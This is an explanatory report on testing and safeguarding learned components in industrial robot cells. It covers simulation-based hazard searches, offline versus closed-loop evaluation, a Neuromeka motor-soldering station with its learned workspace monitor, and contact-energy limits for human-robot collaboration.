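The team gave ten models the requirements documents for four industrial cases: a robot that takes laptops apart, a group of mobile robots in a warehouse, a ship whose software predicts its motion, and a robot that loads workpieces into a machine. Each model answered seven questions on topics such as the sources of uncertainty, their effects on safety and possible countermeasures. Two practitioners per case, one senior and one junior, then had 20 minutes to rate the answers on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written them.

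Depending on the model, the practitioners agreed with 63–76% of the answers for the machine-loading robot, 65–72% for the laptop robot, 79–86% for the ship and 83–88% for the warehouse. Agreement was lowest in the two cases most like a production cell. The models were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

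The practitioners may have rejected some correct answers. Several had worked in only one of development, testing and operations, and they disagreed or stayed neutral when an answer concerned a phase they did not know. This matters for a production cell because the integrator and the factory's staff each have only part of the relevant knowledge. Perhaps most usefully, the models also named realistic uncertainties that the practitioners had not considered.

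### Agreement and completeness

A list of uncertainties can be incomplete even if experts agree with most of it. Suppose a model proposes 40 uncertainties for a cell and the experts accept 34 of them, or 85%. Those 34 cover 68% of the conditions that matter if the hall has 50 of them, but only 17% if it has 200. The acceptance rate is 85% in both cases because the experts only judged what was on the list.

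Comparing two teams' lists gives a rough idea of how many conditions both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 relevant conditions, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's conditions. If the teams worked independently and every condition was equally easy to find, the second team should also have found about half of all the conditions. That makes about 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10), of which the teams have found 25. Language models trained on much the same text are not independent, and some of the ten models did give similar answers. Their lists would overlap too much, so the estimated total would be too low.

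A taxonomy can help people think of more entries. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar et al., 2026) presents one called UncerTax. It covers how practitioners identify uncertainties, where these come from, what they affect, how to reduce them, and real cases. It also describes each uncertainty along 12 dimensions, including its type, the phase in which it arises, how long it lasts, how severe it is and whether it spreads to other components. An engineer at CORAL who asked which faults spread would have a good chance of thinking of the lamps, which affect the camera, the detector and the classifier in turn.

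The categories can also make a risk seem lower than it is. In one worked example, the taxonomy classifies a sensor's datasheet tolerance of ±0.5 mm as a static, low-risk uncertainty. That suits a new sensor, but one that drifts by 0.02 mm a day, as in the earlier example, would drift by the full 0.5 mm in 25 days.

UncerTax is based on the practitioners' answers and the reviewed model outputs from the 2025 study, so it may omit uncertainties that are missing from both. Sartaj and colleagues built RoboULM around it, a tool with which an engineer questions a language model about a robot's requirements and refines the answers. Sixteen practitioners tried the tool for 40 minutes each and rated its usefulness at an average of 3.75 out of 5 and the model's responses at 3.56. These ratings measure usability, and nobody compared the resulting lists with problems that later occurred. A more direct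 test would give the tool the original requirements of a cell that has run for five years and count how many of the cell's recorded problems appear on the list.

Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, sort the reasons a robot may need to adapt into six categories: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. They surveyed practitioners and researchers, with open questions about needs missing from the list, and received 46 responses. The knowledge category separates information that was never there from information that has become outdated, much like the distinction between unrecorded conditions and outdated records. It also covers details that designers simplify on purpose, such as the contact between a wheel and the floor, which are easy to forget because leaving them out was once sensible.

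### From a harmful event to a rule

Adigun and colleagues propose a process for finding out which of the listed conditions are dangerous. The table shows the process applied to their simulated version of the sorting cell, where braking depends on a network that detects the operator's hands.

| Step | In the sorting cell |
|---|---|
| Name a goal and a harmful event | The operator should stay unhurt; the harmful event is that the arm and the operator come closer than the protective distance |
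| Choose domain features and their ranges | Belt speed, illuminance, camera position, contrast between operator and background |
| Simulate the whole cell | Arm, belt, objects, camera, network, controller and operator |
| Search for violations | An algorithm varies the features to bring about the harmful event |
| Label the runs | Each run counts as compliant or non-compliant |
| Fit a decision tree | The tree gives rules for when violations occur |
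| Reduce the risk | Engineers constrain the cell or retrain the network |

The harmful event has to be something the simulator can measure. "The network misses a hand" would be a poor definition, because missing a hand on the far side of the belt may be harmless. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, notes that safety testing often lacks universal rules, so the result depends on the context. For a shared cell, the standards at least supply a protective distance that can be used to define the event.

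The search needs a number that shows how close a run came to a violation. One way to write it is

m(θ) = min over t of [d(t) − S(t)],

where θ is one choice of values for the domain features, d(t) is the distance between person and arm at time t, and S(t) is the protective distance at that moment. A negative m means a violation. If one simulated run ends with a margin of 80 cm and another with 20 cm, neither is a violation, but the algorithm will try more values near those of the 20 cm run. A test that returned only "passed" would give it no such direction.

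Afterwards, the decision tree finds the feature and threshold that best separate the compliant runs from the others, then repeats this within each group. The resulting rules use units a factory can measure in, such as lux or metres per second. This is an advantage over tests that alter single pixels, which may find failures that could not happen in the hall.

### The faster conveyor belt

Adigun and colleagues show how the process found a hazard in the simulated sorting cell. A circle around the arm marks the safety zone. In the safe run, the operator stays outside it.

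The search then raised the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, and both the objects and the arm moved faster. The safety zone grew with the arm's speed, so a hand could now be inside the zone in a position that was previously outside it. The arm and the objects were also no longer synchronized, and the last object fell off the end of the belt. Meanwhile, the operator's left hand was very close to the arm but partly hidden from the camera.

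Each of these conditions might be harmless by itself. A half-hidden hand matters less if the arm is slow, and a large safety zone is no problem if the camera sees everything in it. The combination is dangerous because the network may fail to detect the hand when early detection matters most. A factory might also make these changes together to meet a large order, without thinking of them as changes to the vision system.

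Testing the network on stored pictures could not have found the whole chain, because a single picture of a hand does not show how fast the arm is moving. But the example is only one simulated run, and it does not separate the effect of the larger zone from that of the hidden hand. Engineers would want to repeat it at intermediate speeds, and with the camera better placed, before deciding whether to limit the belt speed or move the camera.

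### Turning the illuminance rule into a requirement

In the same paper, a decision tree built from tests of close collaboration gives the rule that an illuminance below 100, a very dark workplace, is very likely to lead to non-compliance. Adigun and colleagues suggest that engineers ensure there is enough light on the shared workspace. The tree also contains combinations of conditions in which violations become more likely even though illuminance is above 100. For those, the researchers suggest retraining the network with simulated counterexamples.

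A requirement for enough light needs a value, a place and a time before anybody can check it, for example at least 100 lux on the belt where the operator's hands work, whenever the arm can move. It also needs a margin. If the lamps may fade to 70% of their original output and the light meter may read 10% too high, the meter has to show about 157 lux on the first day (100 × 1.1 / 0.7). If the operator's shadow can also halve the light, the reading has to be about 314 lux.

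The threshold may be less exact than it looks, because many tree algorithms place it midway between two neighbouring test values. If the nearest runs were at 60 and 140 lux, the threshold would be 100 lux even though nobody had tested anything in between. A few dozen extra simulations around that value would be enough to locate the threshold more precisely.

### Ranges chosen by people

A search can find a dangerous value only within the range it is given. Adigun and colleagues give an example range of 100 to 10,000 lux. An engineer who used it would never simulate a workplace darker than 100 lux, and so would not find their rule about such workplaces.

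The choice of range also affects which features seem important. Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, applied the process to a collaborative robot with several search algorithms. In the 2024 talk *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*, Felderer, one of the study's authors, reported that the robot's speed contributed most to the results, followed by the person's speed and the waiting times of both, while three features of the diffuse light mattered less. Felderer concluded that the vision component was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but this applies only to the range tested. If the simulated light never became dim enough to hide a hand, lighting would seem unimportant for any network.

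The study also compared three guided algorithms with random tests, using 400 simulations in each run. All three found more failures than the random tests. A genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most promising tests, found the most. The other two, an evolutionary strategy and simulated annealing, found more kinds of failure. Adigun and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a method by the number of failures it finds may be misleading. Five collisions with different causes, for example, may lead to more improvements than fifty that all come from a fast belt.

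### Simulated workers who behave dangerously

Human behaviour is harder to vary in tests than lighting, because people can do many things in many orders. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, let an algorithm control a virtual worker and rewarded the algorithm when the worker got close to a fast-moving robot. The worker could combine five walking movements with six upper-body postures, for 30 possible actions. Each test was a sequence of eight actions, so there were 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible tests.

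The simulated cell had fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. The researchers planted one flaw at a time and allowed each search up to 200 tests. The table shows how many of ten attempts found the resulting collision. The guided searches used two versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of actions more often than others.

| Planted flaw | Random movements | Guided search, version 1 | Guided search, version 2 |
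|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner field too narrow | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot's elbow reaches into the maintenance bay | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The guided searches were clearly better, but the researchers helped them by starting the worker at the relevant end of the cell. They did this because eight actions last only 1.6 seconds in this simulation, and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.6 m in that time. They argue that a user would also choose a sensible starting point, which is reasonable for a known entrance but less so for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

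Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, added mistakes in the order of work. Their simulated worker normally fetches a part, waits for a driverless vehicle to pass, returns and puts the part down in front of a robot. Four actions over six steps give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, but most are impossible, because a worker cannot put down a part before picking one up. Removing these left 266. The program started with sequences that differ from the normal one by few errors, such as a forgotten step or two steps in the wrong order.

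The program calculated a risk score for each sequence. The score is zero while the robot moves more slowly than a set limit, typically 250 mm/s. Above that speed it is e^(−d), where d is the distance between person and robot, so it rises towards 1 as the gap closes. If they touch, it is 1 plus the ratio of the contact force to the permitted force. The researchers counted a score above 1.7 as hazardous. The program first simulated sequences with a normal walking speed and a normal position for the part. It then varied these values in the riskiest sequences to see whether the score rose further.

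| Choice of sequences | Hazardous sequences found in 300 simulations | In 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Riskiest first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Chance of selection proportional to risk | 11.9 | 23.7 |

These are averages of ten attempts. Guidance brought no gain with 300 simulations, probably because the program spent 180 of them on a first look and did not reach all 266 sequences. With 500, it could look at every sequence and had 234 simulations left for the risky ones. Even with 300, taking the riskiest sequences first found hazards closer to normal work, with an average of 2.6 errors instead of 3.0, which makes them somewhat more believable. The random method also drew only from the 266 possible sequences, so the table does not show how much removing the impossible ones helped.

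The risk score misses an important hazard in shared cells, since an arm that slowly pins a hand against a fixture stays below the speed limit and scores zero. Huck and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual worker never takes a different walking path. Because the simulation has only one worker, it also cannot test what happens when one person blocks the camera's view of another. Newer simulations have more varied people. *HRIBench* (2026) combines scripted scenarios with generated human motion, and finds that the robot policies GR00T N1.5, π0.5 and ACT are still substantially limited in collaborative tasks, especially when a person intervenes.

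### MARTENS and the box-stacking robots

A learned vision model can be tested in the same way. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) presents MARTENS, which couples a photorealistic simulator with a genetic algorithm. MARTENS tested two robots, one with a suction gripper and one with two fingers. Each robot picks three cardboard boxes from a belt and places them on a pallet. Each test sets ten numbers, which give the position and rotation of the boxes and the brightness of the light. A test fails if, for example, a box ends up more than 5 degrees out of line.

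The researchers used synthetic pictures to train a separate detector for each robot. Both detectors scored a mean average precision of 0.98 on stored pictures. This measure reaches 1 when a detector finds every object in the right place without false alarms.

| | Suction gripper | Two-finger gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on stored synthetic pictures | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Failures in random tests | 532 of 1,093 | 27 of 1,100 |
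| Failures in guided tests | 794 of 1,082 | 34 of 1,084 |
| Share of all failures in which the detection was acceptable | 3% | 66% |

The guided search found about 50% more failures than random tests for the suction gripper and 26% more for the two-finger gripper. The first difference is convincing, but the second comes from only seven additional failures in about 1,100 tests and could easily be chance. For the two-finger gripper, the search did find many more near-failures, in which the robot completed the task although the detector was noticeably wrong (112, against 33 in the random tests). This fits the search method, which looked for large detection errors, while most of this robot's failures had other causes, such as the open fingers bumping into a neighbouring box.

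Each simulated test with the suction gripper took almost five minutes, so one search with 220 tests ran for about 17 hours. That is a lot of computing for three boxes and one light, but setting up 220 scenes by hand would take far longer.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on pictures from the failed and nearly failed tests and reran those tests, and more than 99% passed. This shows that the detectors could learn the difficult scenes, but it is weak evidence about new scenes, because the detectors had been trained on pictures of the scenes in the test. A new search would have been more informative. On about 100 real pictures per robot, retraining raised the score from 0.911 to 0.915 for the suction gripper and from 0.723 to 0.822 for the two-finger gripper.

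Two kinds of failure remained. An arm sometimes shook just before it put down a box, and the two-finger gripper could not reach between boxes that stood too close together. More training pictures would not increase the space between the boxes, so the engineers proposed speeding up the belt to spread them out. This may be a good solution for the gripper, but in a shared cell it would require the kind of test that had identified the faster conveyor belt as a hazard.

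### Stored pictures and the closed loop

The two detectors in MARTENS had the same score on stored pictures, yet one robot failed in 49% of the random tests and the other in 2.5%. For both robots, the boxes were rotated by up to 30 degrees in the test scenes, slightly more than the maximum of 25 degrees in the training pictures. The score on stored pictures could not show how much accuracy each gripper needed.

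An offline test runs the component on stored data. In a closed-loop test, the component's output moves the robot, which changes the next picture the component receives. Camilli and colleagues write that offline tests usually give more optimistic results than closed-loop tests, and Adigun and colleagues cite evidence that offline tests uncover fewer safety violations.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared the results of 930 runs on a real arm, which had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, with each policy's error on 25 stored demonstrations that were not used in training. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its rest position. The stored demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the person who recorded them had always moved the arm.

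Two other policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error on the stored data when trained on 200 demonstrations, but succeeded in 38% and 73% of their runs. Nearly all the difference came from runs in which SmolVLA did not start. Once the arm moved, the two performed about equally well. Among SmolVLA's models, lower error did go with higher success.

The comparison is imperfect because some policies had to predict further ahead than others, which raises their error. The light was also dimmer in the real runs (117 to 394 lux) than in the demonstrations (about 500 lux), which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still a good example of what stored data leave out. An arm that does not start is harmless, but stored data could miss a dangerous failure in the same way, since people who record demonstrations have good reason to avoid near-collisions.

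Some offline measures predict success better. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that estimates the success of grasping policies from logged data. Its ranking of 15 models had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by real success, compared with 0.48 for another error measure. In *WorldToken* (2026), lower error on stored actions generally went with higher success in simulation, but giving the policy ten past steps instead of five reduced both the error and the success rate.

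*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that recordings are also limited when a person is involved, because the recorded person cannot respond to the robot's mistakes. In the paper's model, every error makes the next one more likely. If the error rate starts at 1% per step and each error adds 5 percentage points, the rate is 26% after five errors, but an offline test would still put it at 1%.

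Unlike a simulator, stored pictures can show the real hall, with its own glare, dirt and scratched parts. Engineers can also easily test a model on thousands of them after every software update. They are useful for rejecting bad models early and checking that an update has not made the model worse, but they are a poor basis for claims about the distance between a person and a moving arm.

### The simulator as an assumption

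A simulator's results apply to the real cell only if the simulator resembles it in the respects that matter. MARTENS used a perfectly calibrated camera to convert pictures into positions, so it could not have found the errors that a tilted or knocked camera causes. The real camera also distorted pictures of the taller boxes in a way that the virtual one did not. The engineers considered this the main difficulty in transferring the two-finger robot's detector to reality.

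Huck and colleagues also assume that the robot always reacts in the same way to the same human behaviour, which is reasonable for a fixed script. Some learned policies use random numbers to generate their movements, so a scene that was harmless in one run may end in a collision in the next, and each scene needs several runs. Faulty simulation models can also produce hazards that do not exist. Ruling these out only takes time, and engineers can do it on the real machine at low speed or with a dummy. If the simulator misses a real hazard, engineers have no result to check.

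Some newer simulators are learned models that generate video of the results of a robot's actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested one on six policies, with 90 matched sessions for each. The simulator's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. Colosseum V2 agreed much less closely with its real arm, though a simulator can predict average success well and still be wrong about rare contacts with a person. *SC3-Eval* (2026) found that its own learned simulator lost accuracy mainly in tasks outside its training data. Such a simulator may therefore be least reliable for the unfamiliar conditions that engineers most want to test.

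### Failures found and failures to expect

In *VLAMotor* (2026), 1,108 of 1,200 generated tests (92%) made a vision-language-action model fail. The tool is good at finding difficult scenes, so this rate does not predict how often the same robots would fail at their tasks in a factory.

Suppose a search runs 400 simulations of a cell. It soon finds violations in the dark, so it does 300 of its runs below 100 lux, and 285 of those end in violations. The other 100 runs are all safe. The overall failure rate of 71% only reflects which conditions the search tested most. The decision tree would also give a 95% likelihood of violation in dark conditions, which is probably too high for the real cell because the search will have combined darkness with the worst belt speeds and hand positions it could find. Random tests that treat every brightness as equally common do not solve the problem either.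 Estimating how often the cell will fail requires tests that follow its operating profile.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Both guided searches by Huck and colleagues sometimes missed the robot's elbow in the maintenance bay, although the researchers had planted that flaw and it was there every time. The researchers state that their method can't guarantee safety and should supplement other kinds of hazard analysis. Before trusting a clean result, engineers can plant flaws of their own, such as a shortened scanner field or a missing piece of fence in the model, and see how often the search finds them.

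## Limiting how much change reaches the learned component

Once engineers know which conditions are dangerous, they can keep those conditions away from the learned component, as a hood with its own lamp would do for CORAL's belt. This lowers the failure rate, but only for changes that somebody anticipated. Engineers can also accept that the component will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences, for example by running the arm too slowly to injure anyone. The component then fails just as often, but the protection also covers changes that nobody foresaw.

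The robot maker Neuromeka owns a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea, where it installed a robot that solders cables to electric motors. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes what the engineers fixed in place, what they left to learning and what went wrong.

### What the engineers fixed in place

Each motor needs three cables. One robot arm puts the motor on a worktable and pushes each cable through a hole in the circuit board, with only 0.3 to 0.6 mm to spare. A second arm solders the joint. People used to do this by hand, because the motors arrive in random positions, the cables bend, and depth cameras measure thin or shiny parts poorly.

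| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LED lamp on the worktable | Keeps the light steady during insertion and soldering | The lamp can fade or fail, and the board still reflects |
| Jig and clamp | Hold the work in place and make room for the bulky tools | The holes still vary in position, within a sector of about 60 degrees |
| Mask | Blacks out everything except the motor to be picked up | The software may mask the wrong object |
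| Crop | Shows the insertion policy only 60 × 60 pixels around the hole in each camera picture | Another network has to find the hole first |
| Force check | Detects a stuck cable with a load cell under the jig, pulls it back 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again | A cable can go in badly without much force |
| Script | Sets the order of the steps and moves the arms along taught paths between them | It relies on a learned signal that a step is complete |

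Learned policies control only three steps: picking up the motor, inserting the cable and bringing the soldering iron to the joint. During insertion and soldering, the engineers let a policy shift the tool but not tilt or turn it, so a wrong output may make the tool miss the hole but will not swing the gripper round.

Cropping the image to the area around the hole removes many changes at once. These include cables the robot has already soldered, which distracted a policy that saw the whole image, and a stranger's sleeve at the edge, which might do the same. But if the network that finds the hole picks the wrong place, the policy receives a normal-looking crop of that place.

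Changes in light still caused problems. The engineers first located the motors with Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a written description, but abandoned it because changing light, reflections from the circuit boards and clutter made it unreliable. Its replacement compares small patches of the camera image with a reference image of a motor. The arm in the final system still has to correct its position several times before it grips, partly because of reflections and lighting.

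This structure reduced the need for training data. The engineers recorded about 8 minutes of data for picking up motors, 20 for insertion, 4 for soldering and 9 for finding the holes. These figures somewhat understate the total effort, since development and integration took about a year.

### 108 motors and five interruptions

The station produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes of net running time. Of its 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 322 (99.4%) succeeded. Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so the failures affected two motors. The success rate per motor was therefore 98.1% (106 of 108).

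Both failures had the same cause. The tip of the cable landed on the edge of the hole, and the arm kept pushing until the cable bent and snapped in. The cable and the gripper then vibrated, and for a moment the cable was fully inserted. This triggered the policy's success signal, so the script ended the step. When the vibration stopped, the cable was only partly in the hole, and it came loose during later handling. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

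The load cell did not prevent either failure, presumably because a thin cable bends before it presses hard on the motor. The engineers have since changed the script so that the success signal must last for half a second before the step ends. The repair was easy because the fault lay in one signal between two modules. With a single large policy, they would probably have had to collect more demonstrations and hope that the behaviour changed.

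The station also stopped three times, once because the solder feeder jammed and twice because the operator forgot to load cables into the holder. The net running time excludes these stops. The script relied on the cables being there, but nothing in the cell checked. The lamp, the jig and the crops control only how the work appears in the camera image, so they could not prevent the operator's mistakes.

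After the run, the engineers added checks for eight kinds of anomaly and tested each in 60 trials. The checks detected every wrong motor size and lighting fault, 96.7% of missing or incorrect cables, and 78% of soldering failures. The lower detection rate for soldering failures is a good reason to keep the human inspection every 12 to 15 minutes.

### A general policy with the same data

Neuromeka's engineers compared their controllers with several alternatives, including a version of the vision-language-action model π0.5 that they had fine-tuned for the three learned steps. Each method made 150 attempts per task, and Neuromeka's controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time on every task. π0.5 was less successful, and on insertion it did worse than a conventional method that locates the cable and the hole in camera images and steers the arm with hand-designed rules.

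π0.5 had little trouble reaching and gripping a motor. It often gripped at the wrong angle, however, which would have left the holes in the wrong place for the next step. In another test, the engineers trained each policy on ten demonstrations of soldering at one hole and then asked for a different hole. Their own controller brought the iron close to the new hole. π0.5 did not, and changing the written instruction made no difference.

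This is good evidence that structure helps when the work is precise and data are scarce. It is weaker evidence that structure helps when the surroundings change, since the trials varied the motors, holes and cables on a single set of hardware. π0.5 also had only the same few minutes of demonstrations, less than its developers would normally recommend.

### The case for broader training

Many robot developers expect broader training to make such structure unnecessary. Physical Intelligence (2026), the company behind π0.5, published a report by its customer Ultra, which packs online orders with robots. Ultra argues that these models improve "with data scale rather than engineering hours". Using the newer π0.6, its robots packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. At Weave, a laundry-folding company, adding the company's own data to the model's early training halved human interventions.

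Other general models have done at least as well on some tasks. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) reports that GEN-1 has an average success rate of 99% on certain tasks. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, the model learned from half a million hours of real-world data but "does not solve all tasks". Generalist AI also reports that the model's successor, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites a success rate of 99.4% for the robot model DYNA-1 over more than 24 hours of continuous commercial operation, the same rate as on the motor line but over a much longer period.

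*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. The team fine-tuned π0.5 to pick transparent accessory bags from a pile and tuck them into boxes. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of data, which is roughly 30 times as much as Neuromeka used for its hardest task. They still installed light panels to control the lighting and fixtures to keep the box and the bin in place.

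Zhu and colleagues expected a higher success rate. The last two trials used 30 bags each, and the published shares of each kind of failure imply at least 13 failures in each trial. In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up several bags. Zhu and colleagues trace many failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag. More data would not have improved that view, but a better camera position might have made the same data more useful.

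The bags are harder to handle than a motor on a jig, so the two factories do not allow a fair comparison of the methods. Still, the engineers who chose a general model found it worthwhile to control the lighting. In *Toward General Physical Intelligence for Resilient Agile Manufacturing Automation*, Kanta, Tavassoli and colleagues (2025) favour general models for factories but warn that a purely end-to-end approach can be brittle. They also describe a trend towards systems with separate layers for planning and control.

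Broader training will probably replace some of the structure, especially where products change often. A new motor may require a new jig, new taught paths and new data for finding the holes, whereas a general model might need only a few demonstrations. The case for relying on training is weaker where people share the cell. Ultra's remote team steps in when the model gets stuck, which is a sensible way to get an order finished but too slow to prevent an injury. Even if a future model works equally well in any light, a fixed lamp seems worth its low price because it leaves fewer conditions to test.

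### The learned workspace monitor

Neuromeka also used machine learning to watch for people around the unfenced station. A laser scanner in one corner measures the surroundings in three dimensions. The software divides the space into 5 cm cubes and marks those that contain the robot, its tool or something else. Ten times a second, a neural network predicts which cubes contain an obstacle, including cubes that the scanner cannot see directly.

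The station has a stop zone, which covers the space where the arms work, and a slow-down zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the edge of the table. If the network predicts obstacles in more than 0.1% of the stop zone, the arms stop. If it predicts them only in the slow-down zone, the arms slow to 70% of normal speed.

The 0.1% threshold is less strict than it sounds. The stop zone contains about 8,900 cubes, so it takes nine of them to trigger a stop. A flat hand of 18 by 9 cm fills about eight cubes if it lines up with the grid, and more if it lies across several rows. A forearm would easily exceed the threshold, but a hand that has only just entered the zone might not.

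The network's training data contained no real people. The network learned from simulated boxes, 30 to 50 cm long, that moved around a model of the workstation, so it does not depend on what people wear. The engineers added about seven minutes of real scans, recorded with nobody present, to teach it what an empty station looks like.

The engineers recorded scans while the cell produced ten motors with workers nearby, then replayed the scans under different rules to estimate how much the monitor would disrupt production.

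| Rule | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Learned monitor with fixed zones | 9% |
| Learned monitor with a stop zone that grows with the arm's speed | 11% |
| Immediate stop if anything comes within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |

The learned monitor adds about 14 seconds to a normal cycle of 159 seconds, and the fixed-distance rule adds about 37. The actual run produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or 172 seconds each, which fits the estimate for the monitor. Learning may not explain the whole difference, because the fixed-distance rule can only stop the arms, while the monitor often just slows them. A conventional scanner with a slow-down zone might have saved some of the same time, but the comparison did not include one.

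The version with the growing stop zone uses the protective-distance formula with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of only 0.01 seconds. If the arm needed 0.1 seconds to stop, a hand moving at the assumed 2 m/s would come 18 cm closer in the extra 0.09 seconds.

The replay measured lost time, not how often the monitor overlooks a person. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* presents the monitor as a research prototype and leaves formal certification for later work.

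### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows contact between the robot and a person, but keeps it below the limits for pain or injury. Because the robot does not need to see people, this method still works in the dark or when workers wear new uniforms.

The limits come largely from experiments in which researchers in Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how the standards turn such a limit into a speed. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The spring must not store more energy than the tissue can take:

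½ · [m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)] · v² ≤ F² / (2k)

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact, m_H is that of the body part, v is the speed at which they meet, F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the tissue. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v_max = (F / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

A hand has an effective mass, m_H, of about 0.6 kg. Suppose the moving parts of an arm weigh 20 kg. Under the standard's simple rule, m_R is half of this plus the payload, so it is 10 kg with an empty gripper and 15 kg with a 5 kg part in the gripper. A hand trapped against a tabletop cannot move away, so m_H is effectively infinite. The table shows the permitted speed in each case for the same force limit, relative to the speed for a free hand and an empty gripper.

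| | Hand free to move | Hand trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper | 100% | 24% |
| 5 kg part | 99% | 19% |

The heavier part hardly changes the permitted speed when a hand is free, because the arm knocks the hand aside whichever part it carries. When a hand is trapped, the heavier part lowers the permitted speed by about a fifth, and the trapping itself lowers it by about three quarters. A factory that switches to a heavier product therefore has to check where a hand could get caught as well as how much the new part weighs.

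Zanella and colleagues report that the simple mass rule is often too cautious but can underestimate the danger in some arm positions, because the effective mass depends on how the arm is bent and on the direction of the impact.

### What the 0.295 J figure assumes

Neuromeka's engineers calculated that the energy of the arms peaked at 0.295 J during slowed operation, below the limit of 0.49 J for a hand. They took their limits from Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024). *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* lists the limits by body part, tool shape and type of contact. The table gives some of these limits in joules.

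| Body part | Blunt tool | Edge, person free to move | Edge, person trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The peak of 0.295 J is safe for a blunt tool that hits a hand, an arm or the chest. It would be too high for an edge that hits the upper arm or chest, and almost 15 times too high for an edge that traps a hand. Neuromeka's analysis assumes blunt contact with a person who can move away, but one of its arms carries a soldering iron, which is not very blunt and can burn a hand at any impact energy.

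The worktable makes a trapped hand more likely. The rigid jig that keeps the motor in place for the policy is also a hard surface under the gripper, and the arm pushes cables down towards it. The stop zone should prevent such an accident by stopping the arms before a hand gets that far, but it relies on the uncertified monitor.

The analysis also leaves out the head, because the tools work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. That is below the face of a standing adult, but not below the face of someone who bends down to look at a jammed feeder or kneels to pick up a cable. For the face, the peak energy is 2.7 times the limit. The engineers calculate that slowing the arms to about 43% of normal speed, instead of 70%, would reduce it to 0.11 J.

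Thumm and colleagues also assume that nobody actively moves into a painful contact, so the impact speed is no higher than the robot's speed. If a worker's hand moves towards the arm as fast as the arm moves towards the hand, the impact speed doubles and the impact energy quadruples.

### Learned and conventional safety functions

Staying within the energy limit depends on the learned monitor, so the two are not independent safeguards. The figure of 0.295 J applies to arms that have slowed to 70% of normal speed, and they slow down only if the monitor detects somebody. Energy grows with the square of the speed, so at full speed the peak would be about 0.60 J (0.295 / 0.7²), which exceeds the limit for a hand even with a blunt tool. The robot can also stop when it senses a collision, but Thumm and colleagues note that such reactions come too late to reduce the first peak of force much.

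Robot makers have been cautious about giving learned components this kind of responsibility. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics, the parent of the robot maker Universal Robots, says that safety is a deterministic process while AI is probabilistic. Ordinary sensors also fail at random, and safety standards limit how often they may do so, which makes the contrast a little too neat. But a manufacturer can measure a relay's failure rate before selling it, while a neural network's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives in each factory.

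Conventional alternatives to fences have also improved. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes an ultrasonic sensor that works independently of any camera or AI software and is already in use on industrial robots. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the fenceless safety system of another robot, the SR-1, received performance level d certification after 20 months. Such products weaken the argument that a factory needs a learned monitor to remove its fences. They may still have trouble in a cluttered station like Neuromeka's, where simple distance rules produced many false alarms. Nobody has compared them with the learned monitor there.

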